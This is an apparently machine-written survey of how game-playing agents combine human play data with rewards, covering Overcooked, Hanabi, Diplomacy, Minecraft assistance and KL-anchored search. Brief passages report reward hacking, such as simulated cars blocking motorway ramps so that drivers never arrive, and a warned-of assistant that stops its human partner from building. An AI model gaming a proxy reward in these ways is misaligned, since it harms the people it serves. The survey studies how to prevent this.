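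That earlier training may now matter more than recorded play. Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% of tasks on the Minecraft benchmark where Game-TARS scored 64.5% and SCRIPT2PLAY 69.6%, and Liu and colleagues list no gameplay training for Gemini. Such models were probably trained on many guides and forum posts about Minecraft, so they may still be learning from players, through text instead of recorded key presses.

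## Which agents cooperate better with people?

An agent that beats strong opponents may still be a bad team-mate, because a team-mate also has to do what the other player expects. Suppose two cooks carry food round a ring-shaped corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. The team earns a point if both walk the same way round and nothing if they meet head-on.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
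|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

If the agent goes clockwise with probability p and its partner does so with probability q, the team's average score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so both go clockwise with the same probability, p. Suppose the random starting weights give p = 0.51. Going clockwise then earns 0.51 on average and going anticlockwise earns 0.49, so training raises p. As p rises, going clockwise earns more, until both copies always do it and score 1. If p had started at 0.49, the copies would have settled on anticlockwise and also scored 1. But if people in this kitchen always walk anticlockwise, the agent that learned to go clockwise scores zero with them.

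The reward here measures exactly what the designer wants, and the agent earns as much of it as possible with its training partner, but it lacks the value of q for people. The designer could add a bonus for walking anticlockwise, but would first have to find out which way people walk. Recordings of play already contain that information.

Real games involve many choices like this. If a game has ten, and training settles each one at random between two options, only about one run in 1,024 will match people's choices on all ten.

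### Why opponents are easier than partners

AlphaGo Zero also learned only from games against itself, but Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games an agent doesn't need to know how people play. Suppose a goalkeeper saves every penalty that goes to the side they dive to. If they choose left or right at random with equal probability, they save half the shots on average, whatever the striker does.

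The keeper's policy is part of an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the agent at least its equilibrium score, on average, against every opponent. The opponent in the equilibrium is already making the best possible reply, so no other reply can lower the agent's average score. Two training runs may reach different equilibria, but each policy has the same guarantee.

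*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows that expecting a person to play perfectly can hurt an agent when the two share a reward. In the paper's competitive example, the agent picks a move that should earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the person makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst result available.

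### Cooking with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate for 20 points. The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks have to agree on which way to move around a ring, and in another they are in separate rooms and have to pass things across a counter.

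The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning to build a model of a human player. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this clone as its partner. The agent learned to maximise the hand-written reward for serving soup rather than to copy people, and used the human data only to learn what kind of partner to expect. Two other agents learned without human data, one by self-play and one in a small population of agents that trained together.

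Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Those two were also the kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people. In some cases, people scored higher with this agent than pairs of people did.

The self-play agents' failures resembled the corridor example. In the ring, they usually expected one direction of travel and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while its partner filled the other. The agent trained with the clone used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

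The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, where a second clone stood in for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people, unlike a clone, learn to work around a stubborn agent. They also considered another explanation for the advantage, that a clone's erratic play simply prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out, and later work makes it look more plausible.

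### Superhuman with two players, out of step with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison between a competitive game and one that needs allies. Seven players fight for control of Europe, writing their orders secretly and revealing them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another to win a contested territory. The supporting player has to name the exact move, so the support fails if two allies pick different targets. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from their orders.

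In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but is zero-sum and allows no alliances. DORA played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 78% of the available points after a correction for luck.

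The theoretical guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and DORA's policy was some way from one. A program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of their games. The top players did not find the weaknesses it exploited, but the result shows that a superhuman agent can still lose badly to some opponents.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared four agents in the seven-player game by putting one copy of an agent among six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds search to a network trained on them. DORA and the fourth agent used similar reinforcement learning, but the fourth started from networks trained on human games.

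| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Among six SearchBots, the human-started agent scored more than twice an equal share, while DORA scored less than an equal share. But a lone SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. Each group seems to have its own way of playing, which outsiders can't join. A second training run of DORA supports this, because a lone DORA from either run scored only 3% to 8% among six from the other. Both runs used the same method and each failed with the other, so a difference in skill can't explain the low scores.

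*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022), which keeps its own agents close to human play, describes DORA as playing poorly with agents other than itself. That is slightly too harsh, since DORA scored above an equal share among the DipNets. A more serious limitation is that the seven-player tests included no people. SearchBot learned from human games, but it is only a substitute for human players.

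### Varied partners instead of human data

The corridor agent failed because it had trained with only one kind of partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) varied the partners without recording human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. First, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at three points: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. The 96 saved partners differed because the separately trained agents had settled on different conventions and the early versions played like beginners. Second, they trained a new agent with partners drawn from this pool, keeping those partners fixed so that only the new agent learned.

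In the corridor, about half of such a pool would walk each way. An agent that always went clockwise would get 50% of laps right on average. An agent that remembered its partner's direction from the first lap and then followed it would get the first lap right half the time and every later lap right, averaging 95% over ten laps. Training with the pool therefore rewards adapting to the partner, and self-play never does.

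Strouse and colleagues tested the Fictitious Co-Play agent with 114 people in their own version of *Overcooked*. Each person played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways, and after every two games said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a clone of human players. People also preferred it to every alternative, although their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

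When a clone stood in for a person, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game if the training pool had included unskilled partners, but only 4.7 if it had contained just the finished agents. People often stand still or take a poor route, and an agent trained only with experts has had little practice at waiting for such partners.

This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate in *Overcooked* without human data, but weaker evidence that human data is of little use, because the clone learned from only half of the five games recorded in each kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had at least twice as many. *Overcooked* also has few conventions to learn. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool, and that a reward that doesn't match how people approach a task would still produce a poor partner.

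Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general habits of coordination. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has found this, and introduces a method that varies both the kitchens and the partners. The method did better than those it was compared with, including in collaboration with people. The network's internal state also indicated how skilled its partner was, which suggests that it had learned to tell partners apart.

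*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a range of deliberately imperfect partners and then tested them with 40 people. Its agent coordinated well with the participants, but scores were generally lower than between agents because participants differed in how well they knew the game. The study also counted collisions per delivery and asked people how fluent the teamwork felt. These measures are useful because a team can score well even when one member does most of the work.

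In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooter Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents saw no human play, but constantly changed team-mates, opponents and maps. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. In the researchers' tournament, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a team-mate, and then won about 5% of games.

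Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar team-mates, including people. It shows that a person and an agent can play together without hindering each other too much. But the agents reacted to a new opponent in about 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.56 for people, and hit their target with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. A team-mate that fast and accurate helps even if it ignores its partner. Carroll and colleagues object for the same reason to drawing conclusions about coordination from this game.

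### High scores with a partner people dislike

An *Overcooked* player can make some progress alone, but players of the card game Hanabi depend on each other almost completely because they can see their partner's cards but not their own. The team builds five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a few shared tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good players agree to read more into a hint than its literal meaning.

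Self-play agents invent their own meanings for hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents in the card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

One remedy is Other-Play, which uses the fact that the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. It shuffles the colour names differently for each partner during training. A convention that gives red a special meaning then fails, so the agent has to find one that works under any naming. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for two-player games:

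| Agent | How it was made | With itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | self-play | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX | self-play with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | self-play with shuffled colours | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The scores come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. Even so, SAD+AUX played well with unfamiliar agents but badly with people, so a good score with unfamiliar agents doesn't guarantee one with human partners. Intentional AI was by far the weakest when paired with itself but nearly matched Other-Play when paired with people.

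Siu and colleagues then compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent, which uses common human conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, and thought it was the better player.

Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play worse than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. This may be because experienced players rely on conventions, which Other-Play kept breaking. One participant complained that the agent threw away cards after being given information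 about them.

The study was small, and it didn't test imitation, because neither agent had learned from recordings. But it shows that a designer who measures only the score can choose the partner people like less. Strouse and colleagues found a milder form of this in *Overcooked*, where people served about as much soup with the clone-trained agent as with one from a population trained without human data, but preferred the clone-trained agent.

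A larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had 241 people play Hanabi with a range of agents. A team's score was a weaker predictor of whether people liked an agent than three other measures, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) introduces two questionnaires that ask people about their partners, based on 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and with two agents.

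### How much human data does a good partner need?

Two studies of Hanabi reached different results. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), agents trained with human data played with strangers, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. One of the agents had trained alongside a clone of human players, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. With the same range of partners, the agents scored higher overall than human experts with over 500 hours of experience, though the experts did better when paired with other experts. Each group played few games, and many advanced players are used to regular partners, so the result may overstate how well the agents compare with experts. It is still the best evidence in this report that agents trained on human data can be good partners in a game that relies on conventions.

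In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) asked how well agents can do with much less data. They had more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players share many conventions. They released only 1,858 of these games and used the full collection to build human-like test partners. They trained each partner to imitate human play, then improved it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from human play. Agents played 1,000 games with these partners, and a team that made three mistakes scored zero.

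| Agent | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 |
| Trained with a clone as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Trained with a clone as partner | full collection | 22.59 |

Off-Belief Learning ranked first among the agents that kept to the data limit, and it used no human games. It starts with an agent that takes every hint literally. Each later level learns to read more into hints, assuming that its partner acts like the level before. This keeps the conventions close to what the cards and hints show, so a person has some chance of following them.

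Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in Hanabi than in *Overcooked*, as Strouse and colleagues had feared it would in complex games. Its pool of 36 separately trained agents covers only a tiny fraction of the possible conventions in Hanabi, and probably few that people use.

The clone was the worst partner, even though it predicted human moves better than any other agent in the table that used the small dataset or none. It had learned from successful games, with an average score above 23, so it probably hadn't learned how to play once a game went wrong. In Hanabi, a few errors can reduce the score to zero. Accuracy at predicting human moves is therefore a poor guide to how well a clone cooperates when it has little training data.

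With the full collection, training beside a clone gave the highest score. That comparison favours human data, because the test partners had learned from the same games. The ranking also comes from tests with programs instead of people. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that their partners predicted human moves well and gave hints about as often as people do, but say they still need to test them with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that clones in *Overcooked* did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so tests with clones can miss differences between agents.

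An agent doesn't have to learn a convention from recordings if players have already explained it in a guide. When Dizdarević and colleagues described the website's conventions to DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, its score rose from 5.43 to 9.91. Each figure comes from only 100 games, and much stronger models now exist.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

In *Overcooked* and Hanabi, both players know what earns points, but a helper in Minecraft may not know what the other player is trying to build. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

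Every correct change to a block earns the team 1 point and every wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability c, placing it earns on average

c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

The assistant should therefore place a block when it is 80% sure the block is right, for an average gain of 0.6, but not when it is only 30% sure, because it would lose 0.4 on average. An untrained assistant that picks one of ten block types at random is nearly always wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, as a result, a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing.

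The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on it. One part of the network predicts which block belongs in each place and another predicts what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess. Working with a simulated builder, it built about a quarter of the house.

The simulated builder had to behave like a person, so Laidlaw and colleagues again needed human data. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping. Builders trained only to maximise the reward worked much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. A clone predicted people's actions well but was too slow, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. They chose piKL, which adds planning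 to a clone and finished 75%.

They compared the result with an assistant trained by imitation. This assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict what a builder would do, then learned to copy the human helper in the recordings. After a practice round, sixteen people each built the same house alone and with three different helpers, in varying order.

| Helper | Share of house built, with simulated builder | Helpfulness rated by people (1–5) |
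|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and its responses to corrections impressed them. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others, a response it had not copied from anyone. If the person breaks a block, they probably want a lower wall, so the other blocks at that height are probably wrong too.

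The comparison somewhat disadvantages imitation. Only nine of the recorded sessions included a human helper to copy, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of them. A helper's actions also depend on a guess about the goal that isn't recorded, so an imitator would probably need many more examples than AssistanceZero did. AssistanceZero instead used the same few sessions to learn how a builder behaves.

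The reward was also unusually easy to write because each house had a fixed blueprint, so a program could check every block during training. A player who makes up the house as they go has no blueprint, and may care about things other than the finished building, such as placing the last block themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues warn of a related danger with another reward they tried, which counted only the assistant's own blocks. An assistant trained this way might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work instead.

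## How can human data and a reward be combined?

The simulated builder in the AssistanceZero experiment used piKL, a method that adds planning to a model trained to imitate human play. The agent pursues a reward but is penalised for departing from human play. Game developers can use the same idea for opponents and team-mates.

### The price of departing from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start from a clone of human play, τ, which they call the anchor policy. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

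Σₐ π(a) u(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

Here u(a), the utility of action a, is the total reward the agent expects from taking it. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = τ(a) exp( u(a)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(a) = λ log [π*(a)/τ(a)] + λ log Z. If we put this into the first formula, the terms containing τ cancel and leave

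λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( u(a)/λ )

Suppose people in some position choose between three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the moves have utilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70.

| λ | Usual move | Alternative | Rare move | Average utility |
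|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (pure imitation) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.53 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 15% | 78% | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 99.999% | 0.70 |

The switch to the rare move is abrupt because λ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset people's preference for the usual move. People play the usual move 70 times as often as the rare one, so the agent plays the two equally often only if the rare move is worth λ × log 70, or about 4.2λ, more. That threshold is 0.42 at λ = 0.1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.01. The rare move is actually worth 0.20 more, so the agent favours the usual move at λ = 0.1 and the rare move at λ = 0.01.

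An agent that follows the formula never chooses an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, however high the action's utility. This could keep the agent away from loopholes that no person uses. But neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so a large enough reward can still lead the agent to choose an action that the anchor makes very unlikely.

### Search that predicts people better

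In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use AlphaZero's existing tree search, because it already favours moves to which its network assigns high probability. This has approximately the same effect as a KL penalty. They replaced AlphaZero's network, which was trained through self-play, with one trained on human games, and varied how strongly the search favoured that network's most probable moves. They searched only 50 continuations per move.

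| Network and the players it predicts | No search | Best anchor strength | Weakest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that search made Maia worse at predicting people. Search has the same effect in the last column, but a stronger anchor reverses it. The gains in accuracy are small, yet the agents with search won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it. Over this range, search can make an agent both stronger and slightly more human-like. It improved predictions most for the strongest players, as we would expect if they calculate further ahead. Jacob and colleagues did not test these agents against people.

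*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) also combines a human model with search, but uses the search only to help predict what a person will play. Maia-3 first proposes 16 moves, and a chess engine such as Stockfish scores them. A small network trained on human games then uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Training doesn't reward the network for a strong move that the person didn't play, so the designer doesn't have to choose a λ.

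In blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, Matilda raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, but below 2800 it barely improved on Maia-3. A version trained on the same data without the engine's scores gained almost nothing, so the improvement comes from search. Carlson found a similar pattern in Go, where search helped to predict professionals' moves but not amateurs'. Search helped about as much with games from 2014–15, before professionals could study with strong programs, so the model was probably detecting human calculation rather than memorised computer moves.

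For a developer who wants opponents of ordinary strength, this means a good clone may not need an engine. Carlson also had to remove accounts that belonged to engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Before this filtering, these accounts supplied 76% to 98% of the positions in the samples from players rated above 3000. A "human" model trained on those unfiltered samples would have learned largely from computer play.

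### Anchoring an agent in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the six other players do at the same time, so piKL simulates the turn many times. Each time, every simulated player chooses approximately by the formula above, using each action's average result against the moves the others have chosen so far. Every simulated player has the human anchor, so the agent plans against opponents who play roughly as people do.

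Jacob and colleagues tested different values of λ by putting one piKL agent among six clones. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the same kind of search without an anchor and also predicted human orders better. In a mixed pool of eight programs, however, it scored 32.9% and the unanchored search scored 31.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 points on each, so the advantage in strength is uncertain.

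Starting from human data is not enough to keep an agent close to human play. An agent that started from networks trained on human games, but had no penalty for deviating from them, matched only 37.8% of human orders. DORA, a similar agent that learned without human data, matched 29.1%.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* extends piKL into an agent called Diplodocus. Using a single λ means modelling all players as equally ready to depart from typical play, but some players follow habit and others calculate. Diplodocus therefore treats each player's λ as unknown and draws it from between 0.0001 and 0.1 when it simulates a turn. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It also uses this kind of search during self-play training, so it learns how good a position is when play from there is strong but still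 human-like.

At λ = 0.0001, Diplodocus is barely anchored. By the exchange rate above, an advantage of 0.0014 would make it as likely to play an action that people choose one time in a million as one they nearly always choose, if both were among the 30 or so candidates it considers. Its ability to play with people must therefore come largely from predicting them well and much less from copying them.

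The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one of the players was an agent but not which one. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

| Player | Average score | Games | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
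| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 players with at least five games. The two versions of Diplodocus used different values of λ in training. The margins of error are too wide to show that either is better than the best people, as the researchers acknowledge, but both clearly play at an expert level. Three expert players also studied the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, and one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

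BRBot learned to score as much as possible against clones of human players, much as Carroll and colleagues' agent had learned to cook beside one. The tournament results don't clearly show whether BRBot or Diplodocus played better. In a pool of programs, though, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and BRBot 18%, with standard errors of about one point. The researchers attribute this gap to clones making serious mistakes more often than people do, so that an agent trained only against clones learns to rely on mistakes that people seldom make.

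### How little human data can an anchor use?

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combined the two in simulated traffic, where drivers depend on conventions as team-mates in a game do. Their reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no term for keeping to the correct side. They trained a policy to imitate a small amount of human driving, then trained an agent by self-play with a penalty for departing from that policy. They tested the agent among cars that replayed recorded human journeys.

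| Human driving used | Collisions caused by the agent | Left the road | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the agent to thirty minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of trips. But the anchored agent left the road more often than the unanchored one, so its share of successful trips hardly changed. The recorded cars couldn't react to the agent, so this was a limited test of cooperation.

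The half-hour also excludes some of the human data, since the simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from a large set of real recordings. Even so, the method saves a designer a lot of work. Cornelisse and colleagues compare it with GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system that needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

An anchor can also do harm where its recordings give no guidance. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that clones can become more certain of their actions in situations far from the demonstrations, when they should become less certain. For an action such as a steering angle, the KL penalty includes the term

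(μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀²

where μ is the agent's average action, μ₀ is the anchor's, and σ₀ measures how much the anchor's action varies. If the two averages differ by 0.1 and σ₀ is 0.1, this term is 0.5. If σ₀ falls to 0.01, it is 50. An agent that has left the track, and would otherwise learn from the reward how to get back, then pays a huge penalty for ignoring a bad guess.

Rudner and colleagues instead used an anchor that becomes less certain in situations further from the demonstrations, so it pulls less strongly on the agent there. Agents learned much better with it on simulated walking and hand-control tasks. A game developer who anchors an agent to a small set of recordings should check whether the anchor is too certain in situations unlike those recorded.

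### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A penalty on actions can miss a large change in behaviour that builds up from small ones. Suppose people step left or right equally often, while an agent steps left 55% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.005. But after 1,000 steps the agent is on average 100 steps to the left of where it started, and people rarely end up more than about 60 steps away. An agent that favoured left just as slightly on odd steps, and right on even steps, would get the same penalty but on average end up where it started.

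Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulation of diabetes treatment in which the written reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If an agent usually gives slightly less insulin than a sensible policy, its individual actions look similar to that policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore propose penalising the agent for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under a trusted "base policy", which in a game could be a clone of human play.

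They call a written reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with what the designer truly wants in the situations that the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars block the entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the drivers on the ramps never arrive.

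Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the rewards that it collects, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The divergence χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions is from the base policy's. It is the average, over what the agent does, of

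(how often the agent does it) / (how often the base policy does it) − 1

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent gets the same proxy gain by straying further, so that χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

χ² divergence penalises behaviour that people almost never show much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an agent spends 1% of its time on something that people do one-millionth of the time, this adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to χ². The boat circling in the CoastRunners lagoon would probably have received a very large χ² penalty, because few people would spend a race doing that.

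The table shows how each agent did by the true reward in four simulations. Higher numbers are better, but the columns use different scales.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

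Both penalties prevented the collapse, but in the glucose task only the penalty on situations and actions clearly improved on the base policy. For each penalty, the researchers report the best strength they tried, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know it would have to choose the strength some other way. None of the four tasks is a game that people play, so the method still needs a test with human recordings and human judges.

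### Rewarding an agent for passing as human

A program can't calculate this χ² divergence directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and estimated the divergence from its outputs. Adversarial imitation, an older method, uses such a classifier to provide the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon train a classifier to tell whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the agent. The agent practises in the game and earns reward when the classifier attributes its pairs to the expert. The classifier keeps training too, so the agent has to keep reducing the differences between its behaviour and the expert's.

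One common version of this reward is

log D − log(1 − D)

where D is the classifier's probability that the pair came from a person. If something is twice as common in human play as in the agent's, a perfect classifier gives D = 2/3 and the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If the agent does something ten times as often as people, the reward is −2.3. Once the two are indistinguishable, D is one-half everywhere and the reward is zero.

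Unlike behaviour cloning, this method compares the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. A kart that drifts towards the edge of the track is easy to distinguish from the players' karts, so the agent learns to steer back. The designer also doesn't have to list the features that matter, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, because the classifier is trained to find differences. However, the agent must be able to practise in the game. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adds that the learned reward may not correspond to any true reward. It trains the agent to resemble the recordings, but it doesn't necessarily show what the players wanted.

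### Mario with three personalities

*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) compared training with a reward, with adversarial imitation and with both in Super Mario Bros. They wrote a reward for each of three styles of play. All three agents earned 1 point for each new stretch of the level and 5 for finishing. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "collector" earned 2.5 more for each coin or power-up, and the "killer" earned 2.5 more for each enemy killed. They limited how many kills counted in each stretch so that the killer couldn't farm enemies for points.

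The rewards produced competent agents with distinct styles. After training on 50,000 generated levels, the collector could finish 85.5% of unseen levels at least once in ten attempts, compared with 20.2% after training on 100 levels. But the agents' actions were nothing like people's. Arimura and colleagues then trained them further on the original reward plus a reward from a classifier trained on human play.

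| Training | Runner | Killer | Collector | Average agreement | Difference in overall mix of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.643 |
| Imitation only | 0.355 | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.397 | 0.103 |
| Reward, then both | 0.387 | 0.192 | 0.393 | 0.324 | 0.218 |

The first four columns of figures give the share of recorded situations in which the agent's most likely action matched the person's. The last column is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, so lower is better.

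Agents trained only by imitation matched people's actions best, but they were less competent than the reward-trained agents and didn't reproduce their separate styles. One reason is that the human recordings didn't divide cleanly into runners, killers and collectors, and some were used as examples of more than one style. Training with a reward first and then by imitation kept the styles. The killer's ratio of kills to enemies originally in the level rose from 0.853 to 1.109 (it can exceed 1 because enemies can reappear), and the collector's share of the coins rose from 0.565 to 0.915.

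Oddly, the killer got better at killing after learning from people. Extra practice may account for some of the gain, since the second stage still rewarded kills and coins. The killer also ended up much less human-like than the other two, perhaps because ordinary players don't hunt enemies so thoroughly.

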